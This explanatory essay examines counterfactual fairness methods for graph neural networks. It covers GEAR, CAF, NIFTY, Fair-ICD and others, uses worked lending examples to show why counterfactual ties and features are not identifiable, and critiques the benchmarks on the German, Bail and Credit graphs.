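*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023) tested GEAR on another synthetic graph of 2,000 nodes. In this graph, the attribute affects half of the hidden traits and, through them, both features and edges. The true counterfactuals flip the attribute and keep every noise value fixed. Neither NIFTY nor GEAR consistently outperformed the other methods. The paper suggests that GEAR's autoencoder "may fail to generate meaningful counterfactuals", though it proposes a competing method, CAF, which uses real people instead of generated ones. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* also describes GEAR's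 copies as "still non-realistic".

### Testing against a fitted model

On a synthetic graph, the researchers wrote the equations and can compute true counterfactuals. Nobody knows the equations behind Bail or Credit. For these graphs, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple causal model to the data and used its output as the truth when they calculated δCF. In this model, a person who changes group receives the difference between the group averages on every feature:

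x(new) = x + (average of the new group) − (average of the old group)

The model then gives each pair of nodes an edge probability based on how similar their new features are and whether their new groups match. One fitted number, γ, sets how much a group match counts.

This gives Vera's true counterfactual only if group membership caused the entire gap between the averages. In the earlier example where region of birth accounts for one of the three points between the groups, the fitted model would give Vera a score of 2 in group 0 instead of 3. Now suppose the lender approves anyone whose X − 3S is at least 2.5:

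| | S | X | X − 3S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's file | 1 | 5 | 2 | refuse |
| Fitted counterfactual | 0 | 2 | 2 | refuse |
| True counterfactual | 0 | 3 | 3 | approve |

The test detects no violation, although Vera would have received the loan in the other group. A δCF of 0.003 on Bail therefore means GEAR's predictions rarely change under the fitted model. It is good evidence of counterfactual fairness only to the extent that the fitted model is right. GEAR's generator and the test also assume that the attribute is exogenous, so if it isn't, the test may miss the resulting error in GEAR.

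Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models might be possible. They say they tried others and got generally consistent results, but they publish figures for only one.

The formula for edges also has no term for whether two people were connected in the real graph. Vera's tie to Omar is therefore no more likely to appear in the counterfactual than a tie to a stranger with the same features as Omar.

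### Why data cannot settle the counterfactual

A better fit would not solve this problem, because counterfactual ties generally are not *identifiable*, even if we know exactly how often people connect. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) defines a quantity as identifiable if we can calculate it from the available data and assumptions.

In the earlier example, same-group pairs have a tie with probability 0.6 and mixed pairs with probability 0.2. Each pair is one of four types, depending on whether it would have a tie if the groups matched and whether it would have one if they differed. The table shows three ways of dividing pairs among the types.

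| Type of pair | Noise kept | Noise redrawn | Most change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie in either case | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| No tie in either case | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Tie only if groups match | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Tie only if groups differ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| *Pairs whose tie status depends on the groups* | *0.40* | *0.56* | *0.80* |

In the first column, each pair keeps its noise when somebody changes group. In the second, each pair gets new noise, so the two outcomes are independent and 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 of pairs have a tie in both cases. In the third, as many ties as possible depend on the groups.

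In every column, the first and third rows add up to 0.6, and the first and fourth add up to 0.2. All three columns therefore predict the same observed graphs, and even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would reveal only these two sums.

*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a general formula for yes-or-no variables. Applied to ties, it says that the share of pairs whose status depends on the groups is

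P(no tie | groups match) + P(no tie | groups differ) − 2λ

where λ is the share of pairs with no tie in either case. Here this is 0.4 + 0.8 − 2λ. The data allow any λ from 0.2 to 0.4, so the share can be anything from 0.8 down to 0.4.

The choice affects which people remain in someone's network. For the earlier person with eight ties, all three columns give the same average number of ties to each group after a change of group, so a model that only counts contacts by group would receive similar inputs in each case. But on average, four of the original ties remain in the first column and 2.4 in the second, while none remain in the third. Because the contacts are different people, a GNN that averages their savings might receive different inputs.

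*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) constructs a similar example with two binary variables, in which observational and experimental data together do not determine the counterfactual. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) argues more generally that noise under different interventions can never be observed at the same time, so claims about how the noise is related across interventions are "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable". *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats this relation as the modeller's choice, made in addition to a causal diagram that already fits the data.

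Features have the same problem. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that neural networks trained to reproduce data can fit it perfectly and still give different counterfactuals, even when the causal diagram is correct and there are no hidden common causes.

Their argument carries over to the lender. Suppose that U takes the values 1 to 5 equally often and that X = 2 + U in group 1. In group 0, one model has X = U and another has X = 6 − U. Both give group 0 the scores 1 to 5 equally often, so no data can distinguish them. Omar has a score of 7 and Lucia has a score of 3, so their U values are 5 and 1. In group 0, their scores would be 5 and 1 under the first model, but 1 and 5 under the second. GEAR's discriminator would not help choose between the models, because U is independent of the group in both.

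Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the ambiguity disappears under a condition called *monotonicity*. It requires that a single noise variable drives a continuous outcome, and that the outcome either rises with the noise in every group or falls with it in every group. This excludes 6 − U. Monotonicity implies that the best saver in one group would have been the best saver in the other, which is a substantial claim about people. The paper also shows that when several noise variables affect an outcome, one can construct rival models that fit equally well. The theorem therefore does not cover latent codes made up of several numbers, as in GEAR, or yes-or-no ties, which are not continuous.

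A similar condition works for ties, namely that no pair would connect only when their groups differ. The fourth row of the table must then be zero, and only the first column remains. People who deliberately look for friends outside their own group would violate this condition.

Ling and colleagues object that earlier graph generators often rely on unidentifiable models. They instead use an identifiable autoencoder that also estimates hidden causes of features and edges. The survey *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) describes a similar extension of GEAR, GraphCFF, which models the hidden causes as a mixture of bell curves. Such models are identifiable because they assume a particular form for the hidden variables, and that form may be wrong. The causal diagram can be another assumption. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*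 (2025) improves the generator for tabular data but still needs someone to supply the diagram.

### Bounds and candidate causal graphs

When the data are consistent with several answers, an analyst can report the range, which is called *partial identification*. In the tie example, the analyst would report that between 40 and 80 per cent of pairs have a tie status that depends on their groups.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, compute such ranges for variables with a limited number of values. Given a causal diagram, their algorithm repeatedly samples equations and noise distributions that reproduce the data. It calculates the fairness measure for each sample and reports the interval containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

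They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and counted scores above 5 as high. The table shows how much being male would have changed a female defendant's chance of a high score, in percentage points.

| Female defendants | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| At most two prior offences, misdemeanour charge | +8 | +47 |
| At most two prior offences, felony charge | −6 | +31 |
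| More than two prior offences, misdemeanour charge | −36 | +7 |
| More than two prior offences, felony charge | −41 | −2 |

Two of the four intervals don't even settle the direction of the effect. The other two do, but they are about 40 points wide.

For race, the result was exactly zero. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score, but the causal diagram contained no path from race to the score. The algorithm therefore attributed the whole gap to factors associated with race but not caused by it, and classed the score as counterfactually fair. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should still count as unfair. They built the diagram by combining their own background knowledge with the output of a causal discovery algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns in the data. They used a single diagram for each attribute, so the intervals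 don't reflect the possibility that the diagram is wrong.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* addresses that possibility. Data can often establish that two variables are linked without establishing which causes the other. The method sorts variables into definite descendants of the sensitive attribute, possible descendants and definite non-descendants. It then calculates the smallest and largest counterfactual effects over the possible sets of descendants. In a synthetic test with known answers, it produced these bounds for four types of people:

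| True effect | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
| −0.055 | −0.098 | 0.188 |
| 0.211 | −0.023 | 0.232 |
| 0.146 | −0.102 | 0.197 |

The bounds contain the true value every time, but three of the four include zero, so an auditor could not tell whether the model was unfair to those people.

The method can also adjust a model's predictions to limit the worst case within the bounds. On synthetic data with 20 variables, this lowered measured unfairness from 0.211 to 0.044 and accuracy from 85.7 to 83.5 per cent. A model restricted to true non-descendants of the sensitive attribute had no unfairness but only 77.9 per cent accuracy. On COMPAS data the adjustment lowered unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048, but the "true" causal graph in that test was drawn at random from those compatible with the learned graph. The COMPAS result therefore measures agreement with an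 assumed model, as GEAR's δCF does on Bail.

Valério and colleagues audit a classifier under many candidate graphs. They resample the data 100 times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect all the graphs that fit. They then compute each person's counterfactual under every graph and report how much the classifier's output varies. In a test with three variables, they collected 327 graphs, many of them duplicates. Ruling out arrows that point into the sensitive attribute left 109 graphs, and the average variance of a logistic regression's scores fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

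Narrow intervals can come from the restrictions themselves. When Valério and colleagues ruled out a direct effect of the attribute on one feature, the variance of that feature's counterfactual dropped to zero, and it would have even if the restriction were false. Varying the arrows also cannot reveal the ambiguity about ties, because all three columns of the earlier table have the same arrows.

These three methods work on tables of unconnected people. In a network, every possible tie is another unknown. A lender could still use the idea by generating Vera's ties under each of the three columns and checking whether the model's prediction stays the same.

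### Changing the links or the representation

Two methods from 2026 use counterfactual ideas without estimating what a particular person's data would have been with a different sensitive attribute. One of them, FairGDiff by Wang and colleagues, changes how links form and produces synthetic graphs for training other models. It builds on *graph diffusion*, in which a neural network learns to remove noise from corrupted graphs and can then turn pure noise into a new graph.

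FairGDiff labels each pair of nodes as same-group or mixed. For each pair, it finds the pair with the opposite label whose other features are most similar, and copies its label if the match is close enough. Because there are only two labels, the search only determines which pairs have their labels reversed. A learned function then predicts the edges from the new labels and the features, and the diffusion model trains on both the real and the altered graph. The non-sensitive features don't change, so any effect of the attribute on savings would remain.

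FairGDiff is meant to make pairs of nodes from the same group and pairs from different groups equally likely to have an edge. In the German credit graph, it moved the ratio of their probabilities of having no edge from 0.958 to 0.982, where the target is 1. On a graph of basketball players, a GCN trained on the original data had an accuracy of 72.1 per cent and a statistical parity gap of 7.2 points. Training on a graph generated by ordinary diffusion, without the counterfactual step, gave 68.3 per cent and 6.7 points, while training on FairGDiff's graph gave 68.1 per cent and 1.8 points. The counterfactual step therefore narrowed the gap by a further 4.9 points and lowered accuracy by only another 0.2 points.

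However, equal probabilities are a goal for the whole graph and can conflict with a person's true counterfactual. In the earlier example of two towns, religion caused none of the friendships, but FairGDiff's goal would still be to remove the link between religion and friendship. Wang and colleagues report group gaps and edge ratios but do not test whether the prediction for an individual would stay the same if that person's group changed.

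Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, intervene on the representation instead of the graph. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that an outcome would occur with a given cause and would not occur without it. When the outcome is a tie and the cause is matching groups, this probability is in the third row of the earlier table and ranges from 0.40 to 0.60. Under monotonicity it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Liu and colleagues assume monotonicity and no confounding so that they can calculate the probability for a representation and a label with the same kind of subtraction.

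FairSNR trains a network to find a change to each node's representation that is at least a set size but leaves the predicted label the same. The encoder and classifier train against this network, so that any change that large does alter the label. This is meant to keep only the information that the prediction needs in the representation. A figure caption in the paper describes the opposite, bringing the predictions before and after the change closer together. A discriminator separately removes information about the sensitive attribute, much as in GEAR.

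FairSNR's counterfactual is the label that would follow from a different representation. The method does not estimate what Vera's savings or friends would have been in group 0, and Liu and colleagues report only group gaps as evidence of fairness. On the German credit graph, the statistical parity gap fell from 33.8 points with a GCN to 0.6 with FairSNR. The AUC for predicting credit risk fell from 73.5 to 66.2 per cent, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 80.8 to 82.4. But 70 per cent of the clients in the German data are good credit risks, so a lender who approved everybody would also have an F1 score of about 82.4 and no gap. On Pokec-z, a much larger graph from a Slovak social network, the gap fell from 7.0 to 0.9 points and the AUC rose from 75.4 to 76.2 per cent.

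## Can comparable real people replace a flipped copy?

A flipped copy of Vera may not resemble any real person, and a generated copy comes from a network trained without any true counterfactuals. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* proposes looking for counterfactuals among the people already in the data. For example, if a woman received a low credit score, its method, CAF, looks for men with a similar background and the same label. Their savings and friendships are real, so their records can't be impossible. But they are still other people, and whether they can stand in for her counterfactual depends on what "similar" means.

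### How CAF finds and uses matches

CAF's GNN produces a representation h for each node and divides it into two halves of equal length, h = [c, e]. The *content* half c is meant to hold what determines the label, and the *environment* half e is meant to hold what the sensitive attribute causes. The classifier uses only c. For each node i, CAF searches for two kinds of match:

- attribute match: the node j with yⱼ = yᵢ and sⱼ ≠ sᵢ that minimises ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²
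- label match: the node j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ and sⱼ = sᵢ that minimises ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

CAF keeps the ten nearest nodes of each kind and repeats the search every ten training rounds. Most nodes have no known label, so it first trains the GNN on only the labelled nodes and uses the GNN's predictions as labels for the rest.

The full loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + α · L_inv + β · L_suf

L_pred is the classification error on the known labels. L_inv pulls Vera's content half, c, towards those of her attribute matches, so that c loses what distinguishes the groups. It also pulls her environment half, e, towards those of her label matches, so that e loses what predicts the label. A penalty in L_inv, |cos(c, e)|, pushes the two halves towards right angles. L_suf requires h to predict which nodes share an edge. Without L_suf, the GNN could bring the matches together by discarding information about the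 graph.

The search measures distance over both halves of h, although a true counterfactual should differ in e. Suppose each half is a single number and Vera has c = 0.6 and e = 0.9. A member of group 0 with c = 0.6 and e = 0.1 has the same content as Vera but is at a squared distance of 0.64. Another with c = 0.2 and e = 0.7 has quite different content but a squared distance of only 0.20, so CAF ranks that person as the closer match. Searching on c alone would avoid this, but early in training c has not yet been separated from e.

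### Why matching on the label can help

CAF rests on a causal diagram:

S → E → G ← C → Y

E stands for traits that the sensitive attribute S causes, C for the content that determines the label Y, and G for the personal features and contacts that the lender observes. No path leads from S to Y along the arrows, so the two are independent. They become dependent once we condition on G, because G is an effect of both E and C.

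In the equation X = 2S + U, for example, suppose U takes the values 1 to 5 equally often in both groups, and applicants repay if U is at least 4. Then 40 per cent of each group repay. But among applicants with a savings score of 5, those in group 0 have U = 5 and repay, while those in group 1 have U = 3 and default. A lender who knows the score can therefore predict repayment better by also using the group, even though the group has no effect on repayment.

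Here the label gives information about U, so requiring matches to have the same label brings them closer to the true counterfactual. The table shows the score each method would assign to the group 0 versions of group 1 members. It uses a simplified version of CAF's search that matches on the savings score instead of h.

| Score in group 1 | True counterfactual | Flip | Nearest person in group 0 | Nearest with the same label |
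|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Omar) | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 (Vera) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 (Lucia) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Average error* | | *2.0* | *1.4* | *0.8* |

### When the groups have different labels

CAF's diagram implies that both groups have the same share of positive labels, but the shares differ in all three real graphs used in the CAF experiments. Calculated from the label counts for the same datasets in *Causality-Inspired Disentanglement for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the shares are 41.4 and 33.9 per cent on Bail, 72.3 and 64.8 on German, and 78.4 and 72.8 on Credit. The differences on Bail and Credit are more than six standard errors, far too large to be chance.

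When the groups have different shares of positive labels, content that is independent of the group cannot predict every label correctly. On Bail, predictions independent of race would have the same positive rate in both groups, so they would be wrong for at least 3.7 per cent of defendants.

Matching within a label avoids this conflict because it has a weaker goal. At best, it gives c the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. Suppose a classifier on Bail then gives a positive prediction to 80 per cent of people with a positive label and 10 per cent of people with a negative one, regardless of race. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the statistical parity gap is 0.7 · 7.5, or about 5 percentage points. Matching distributions within each label may be a reasonable goal if the labels are sound, but it isn't counterfactual fairness.

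Past discrimination causes a more serious problem. Suppose that employers pay group 0 less, which lowers their savings, and that people repay if their savings score is at least 4. Vera has a score of 5 and repays, but in group 0 she would have had a score of 3 and defaulted. Her true counterfactual therefore has the other label, which CAF's search excludes. CAF would instead match her with a member of group 0 who has a score of 5, and so train the model towards the rule X ≥ 4, which is unfair under the 2017 definition. Requiring the same label would no longer help, because the last column in the table above would become identical to the one before it, with an average error of 1.4.

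Unequal shares of positive labels don't prove that this has happened, since a shared cause such as region of birth could also produce them. But when the shares are unequal, researchers have to explain where the labels came from before matching on them.

### A match is another person

A matched comparison tests whether a model treats two similar people alike, while a counterfactual describes how it would have treated the same person in a different group. A member of group 0 with Vera's score of 5 has a higher U than she does, just as her flipped record would.

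The CAF paper argues that selecting real people "avoids making assumptions about the graph generation process". CAF needs no equation for how edges form, but treating the nearest person as a counterfactual assumes that the distance ignores everything the attribute changed and captures everything else that matters. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* proposes keeping such untestable assumptions separate from the parts of a model that data can test. CAF's assumption is instead built into a learned distance, where it is hard to inspect.

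A match and a true counterfactual agree if the match has the same U, the attribute does not affect the label, and the match's contacts are like those Vera would have had in group 0. For example, if the attribute has no descendants, a member of group 0 with Vera's features and contacts is equivalent to her counterfactual, but flipping her attribute is also exact and doesn't require a search for a match.

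Matching can therefore improve on the flip only if the search can identify comparable people despite the attribute's effects. In the table, the label made this possible. When the label isn't enough, the search has to rely on the representation, but the matches are needed to remove those same effects from the representation. CAF deals with this circularity by starting from a pre-trained GNN and updating the matches during training, but nothing guarantees that later rounds correct early mistakes.

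Matched comparisons are still useful. A lender who refuses Vera but approves a similar applicant from group 0 needs to explain why, whatever the causal model. Both records are also real, so the difference between the decisions can't be due to an impossible input.

### When few people are comparable

Homophily makes good matches scarce. In the earlier example with 25 contacts each, a typical member of group 1 has 20 contacts in group 1, and a typical member of group 0 has five. If group 0 has 500 applicants, the one with the most group 1 contacts would probably have 11 or 12. The ten closest matches for a typical member of group 1 would have about nine to 12.

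Vera's true counterfactual would have about five contacts in group 1 if group membership shaped her friendships, and all 20 if it didn't. The closest matches fit neither case, and they are also the least typical members of group 0.

CAF returns ten matches however far away they are. It could use a distance limit, as Wang and colleagues do in FairGDiff, but people with no counterpart in the other group within that limit would then have no matches. These may be the people whose predictions depend most on their group.

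Unequal group sizes add to the problem. Credit has 27,315 people in one group and 2,685 in the other. In the larger group, 21,409 people have a positive label, and each needs ten matches from only 1,955 people in the smaller group. Each of those 1,955 would serve as a match about 110 times on average, so a few unusual records could influence training on thousands of others.

These group sizes also help answer the earlier question of whether Credit is homophilous. With these sizes, 84 per cent of edges would fall within groups by chance. In the version used by Ma and colleagues, 88 per cent do. If that version has the same group proportions, two nodes in the same group are only about 1.4 times as likely to be connected as two nodes in different groups.

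### The 2023 results

On the synthetic graph where NIFTY and GEAR did not consistently outperform other methods, δCF fell from 11.76 per cent with GraphSAGE to 7.12 per cent with CAF. CAF's authors also trained reduced versions:

| Version | δCF (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 11.76 |
| CAF | 7.12 |
| Without L_inv, the matching term | 10.42 |
| Without L_suf, the edge prediction term | 8.31 |
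| Matches only from the labelled training nodes | 9.72 |
| Without pre-training | 13.47 |

CAF's matching term accounts for 3.3 points of the 4.6-point improvement, and it works better with more people to choose from. Without pre-training, CAF did worse than GraphSAGE, which suggests poor early matches can do harm. CAF's matches were closer in representation to the true counterfactuals than NIFTY's flips or GEAR's generated copies.

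However, CAF's synthetic data follow its own causal model, as GEAR's did. The attribute and the label are independent, the environment traits depend on the attribute, and the content traits depend on the label. The test therefore shows that CAF can work when its assumptions hold, but not what happens when discrimination has affected the labels. CAF's causal diagram would be wrong for GEAR's synthetic graph, where a person's label depends partly on the attribute values around them.

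Labels were also easier to predict in the synthetic graph than in real data. GraphSAGE reached an AUC of 98.4 per cent on the synthetic graph and 74.5 per cent on German. Zhang and colleagues report that GraphSAGE classifies 71.6 per cent of German clients correctly, so more than a quarter of the predicted labels in a search like CAF's could be wrong.

### Replacing neighbours and rebuilding edges

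Later methods drop some of CAF's assumptions but usually add new ones. Fair-ICD, the method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, matches people on their raw features and ignores labels. If a person and their neighbour belong to the same group, it replaces the neighbour with the neighbour's match from the other group.

With the scores in the earlier table, Fair-ICD would replace Omar, who scores 7, with a member of group 0 who scores 5, which is his true counterfactual score. It would replace Lucia with someone who also scores 3, although her true counterfactual score is 1. The average score of Vera's contacts would fall from 5 to 4, whereas using both contacts' true counterfactuals would lower it to 3.

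Fair-ICD is meant for graphs like Pokec-n, which comes from the same social network as Pokec-z and has region as its sensitive attribute. Its users have 16.5 neighbours on average, but only 0.73 of these come from the other region, and 46,134 of the 66,569 users have no other-region neighbours. The replacements raise the average number of other-region neighbours to 8.13 and leave 8,183 users with none. These averages imply that Fair-ICD replaced just under half of the same-region neighbours. It searches only the 3 to 25 most similar nodes for a replacement, and the paper acknowledges that some nodes have no good match. A small network therefore learns to predict the average features of a mixed neighbourhood from a person's own features, and the GNN takes this prediction as an extra input. A discriminator also trains the GNN to hide the sensitive attribute.

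Fair-ICD no longer assumes that the sensitive attribute has no effect on labels. But matching on raw features assumes, as flipping does, that equal features mean the same thing in both groups. It also mixes neighbourhoods regardless of what caused the ties, so in the two-town example it would replace friends whom people would have had anyway.

CDFG, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds a second graph instead of searching for matching people. It gives every node a random value for the sensitive attribute, keeps the other features unchanged, and connects each node to the few others with the most similar features. The encoder processes both the original and new graphs. Training makes each dimension of the representation match across the two graphs and discourages different dimensions from carrying the same information. A learned mask selects half of the dimensions for predicting the label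 and leaves the rest for predicting the sensitive attribute.

CDFG assumes that edges come from similar features, whereas flipping assumes that the sensitive attribute has no effect on edges. Unlike CAF, it doesn't rely on labels to find matches. Its assumption suits German, Bail and Credit, whose edges record similarity, but not a friendship network. Even for those three datasets, the new graph is much sparser than the original. German clients have 44 neighbours on average, but CDFG connects each client to only the three most similar. CDFG also leaves savings unchanged when it changes the sensitive attribute. Because it draws the new value at random, a binary attribute stays the same half the time, so many nodes keep their group.

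In a test on Bail, the statistical parity gap was 1.36 percentage points without altered data and 2.04 with plain flips. It fell to 0.92 with flips and rebuilt edges, and to 0.53 with random values and rebuilt edges. The ranking is uncertain because the standard deviations were between 0.4 and 1.8 points, but rebuilding the edges also reduced the gap on German and Credit.

CDFG also assumes that the factors behind the label are independent of the sensitive ones. Zhang and colleagues derive this from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes producing different variables do not influence one another. But that principle doesn't imply that the variables themselves are independent. In X = 2S + U, the process that assigns people to groups can be separate from the one that produces savings, yet S still affects X. The unequal label shares in their datasets also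 count against the assumption.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, but privacy law or customers' reluctance may keep a lender from recording it. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) adapts CAF's search to work without this data. Its method, Fairwos, trains an encoder to predict the label from the graph and treats each number in the encoder's output as a stand-in for the missing attribute. For each stand-in, it looks for similar real people with the same label but a different value for that stand-in, and pulls their representations together.

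Using stand-ins removes the need for a recorded sensitive attribute but assumes that they reflect the attribute's influence. The encoder learns to predict repayment, not group membership, so a stand-in might just as well reflect careful budgeting. Making the model ignore that stand-in would then reduce accuracy without making the model fairer.

Fairwos comes with a theorem that the information predictions carry about the attribute is at most the sum of what the representation z shares with each stand-in:

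I(s; ŷ) ≤ I(x₁; z) + I(x₂; z) + …

This is not true in general. Let x₁ be the result of a fair coin toss, and let x₂ equal x₁ for people in group 0 and its opposite for people in group 1. Neither number alone gives any information about a person's group. If z records whether the two differ, it identifies the group exactly but shares no information with either number separately, so the bound is zero. The proof also assumes that the attribute affects z only through the stand-ins, but the classifier receives the edges too.

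Fairwos also weights the stand-ins. Wang, Gu and colleagues want to give larger weights to those whose matches are farther apart, which they take as a sign of stronger influence on the prediction, but their formula gives them smaller weights. With distances of 0.2 and 0.6 and a penalty strength of 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

Reported results for Fairwos conflict. On Pokec-z, Wang, Gu and colleagues found that it reduced a GCN's statistical parity gap from 8.1 to 5.0 percentage points. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran it for *Grad2Fair*, the gap rose from 8.2 to 8.7. With GIN, another GNN, the original paper reported a fall from 4.4 to 3.5, but *Grad2Fair* reported a rise from 3.6 to 6.5.

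Sometimes a minority of people do disclose their group. In *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present FairGLite, which trains an encoder on these people to predict everyone else's group. It then reduces the difference between the two groups' representations, giving more weight to people whose group it predicts confidently. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that advantaged groups may disclose more readily, while others hold back for fear of discrimination. FairGLite doesn't need complete records, but it assumes that its confident predictions are right. Confidence is probably highest for people with typical features and contacts, so people who are unusual for their group would have less influence on the fairness penalty.

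Grad2Fair avoids guessing the sensitive attribute. It first trains a deliberately biased model on the half of the training nodes that the model predicts most confidently. It then computes a gradient for each node this model misclassifies, which measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in that person's features. The nodes with the largest gradients get more weight when the final model is trained. This assumes that these nodes come mostly from the disadvantaged group, and the evidence for that varies by dataset. Among misclassified nodes, the two groups' gradients hardly overlapped on German but overlapped completely on Pokec-z before the biasing step. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report results for Credit and Pokec-n without that step. Grad2Fair aims to reduce gaps between groups, and it neither constructs a counterfactual nor looks for a comparable person.

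## What do the experiments show?

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY in 2021 by training five kinds of GNN with and without it. The five were GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN, JK (which combines the outputs of several layers) and Infomax (which learns representations that share as much information as possible with a summary of the graph). They used the German, Recidivism (Bail) and Credit graphs and averaged each result over five runs.

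The table gives five of the fifteen comparisons, with the ordinary GNN's result before the arrow and NIFTY's after it. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Graph and GNN | Flip rate | ΔSP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 21.36 → 1.12 | 41.94 → 15.08 | 74.0 → 70.3 |
| German, GraphSAGE | 8.40 → 0.00 | 23.79 → 6.10 | 74.5 → 70.5 |
| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 6.39 → 0.46 | 1.82 → 6.43 | 91.3 → 92.4 |
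| Recidivism, Infomax | 6.34 → 0.56 | 7.41 → 4.04 | 89.2 → 79.7 |
| Credit, GCN | 2.04 → 0.63 | 10.76 → 12.40 | 73.0 → 71.9 |

NIFTY lowered the flip rate in all fifteen comparisons, by 92 per cent on average. It narrowed the statistical parity gap in thirteen of them, by 44 per cent on average. The table shows the two exceptions. In one of them, Recidivism with GraphSAGE, the gap more than tripled while the flip rate fell to nearly zero.

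AUC fell in twelve of the fifteen comparisons, although Agarwal and colleagues write that these gains did not sacrifice predictive performance. The drop was at most 4 points on German and Credit. On Recidivism, it was 5 points for GCN, 7 for JK and almost 10 for Infomax.

Much of that loss in AUC seems to come from NIFTY's weight normalisation and not from the flips. On Recidivism, a plain GCN had an AUC of 86.5 per cent and a flip rate of 9.0 per cent. Adding only the penalty for differences between copies lowered the AUC to 84.8 per cent and the flip rate to 1.6 per cent. Adding only the normalisation lowered the AUC to 80.0 per cent. The full method had an AUC of 81.4 per cent and a flip rate of 0.8 per cent, so the penalty alone achieved most of the reduction in flip rate.

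### What the flip rate measures

The flip rate measures nearly the same thing that NIFTY's training penalises. A low rate shows that the training worked, but predictions could still change under a true counterfactual.

A model that never receives the sensitive attribute always has a flip rate of zero. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison includes such a model, FairGCN, which is trained against a second network that is itself trained to predict the attribute. Their table lists FairGCN's flip rate as "N/A" because the model does not take the attribute into account. On German, FairGCN's parity gap was 38.1 points, compared with 15.1 for NIFTY with GCN. If the table had listed FairGCN's flip rate as zero, it would have been better than NIFTY's 1.12 per cent, even though FairGCN's parity gap was more than twice as large.

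The group gaps are more independent evidence because NIFTY's loss doesn't include them. However, they don't measure counterfactual fairness, and their size depends heavily on the graphs.

### Edges computed from features

None of the three graphs records who knows whom. Agarwal and colleagues started from tables of unconnected people and calculated a similarity for each pair:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance between the two people's features)

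The distance is a Minkowski distance, a family that includes ordinary straight-line distance. Two people are connected if their similarity is at least 80 per cent of the maximum for German, 70 per cent for Credit and 60 per cent for Recidivism. Suppose Vera's closest match is at a distance of 2, so her highest similarity is 1/3. If the threshold is relative to her own maximum, the German rule connects her to everyone with a similarity of at least 0.267, or a distance of up to 2.75.

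If this distance includes the sensitive attribute, changing Vera's gender can change her edges even if gender has no effect on her finances, and a flip would miss this. Suppose another client is at a distance of 2.7 from Vera on everything except gender. They share an edge if gender is left out of the distance or is the same for both. If gender counts as 0 or 1 and differs, the straight-line distance becomes 2.88 and the edge disappears.

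Agarwal and colleagues' description is ambiguous. Their formula compares full feature vectors, which elsewhere in the paper include the sensitive attribute, but their text describes narrower criteria and mentions demographics only for Recidivism.

The finished graphs give some indirect evidence. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists the share of edges between each combination of group and label. Summing these shares shows that 80 per cent of edges in the German graph join people of the same gender, compared with about 57 per cent expected by chance. In Credit, 96 per cent of edges join people in the same age group, compared with 84 per cent by chance. Either the attribute or features correlated with it must have influenced these edges. For Bail, the figures are 52 and 50 per cent, so race had little influence on the edges even if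 the distance included it.

By the same counts, the German edges reveal little about repayment, since about 59 per cent of them join people with the same label and chance would give 58 per cent. In all three graphs, the edges contain no information that wasn't already in the table of features. A GNN may still benefit from averaging over similar people, but it isn't learning from their relationships, because the data doesn't include any.

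### A model that ignores the edges

Qian and colleagues therefore included a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which most earlier comparisons had left out. An MLP is an ordinary neural network that uses only a person's own features. The team tuned every model and selected the final versions by the same rule. The table shows accuracy followed by ΔSP.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | NIFTY with GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
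| German | 71.4 / 7.25 | 71.5 / 36.67 | 70.4 / 4.79 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.76 | 84.5 / 7.43 | 77.7 / 5.04 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.26 | 73.6 / 11.47 | 73.5 / 8.56 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.76 | 69.4 / 4.76 | 64.5 / 3.51 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.57 | 70.2 / 7.84 | 65.6 / 5.66 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.00 | 72.0 / 2.03 | 62.4 / 6.21 |

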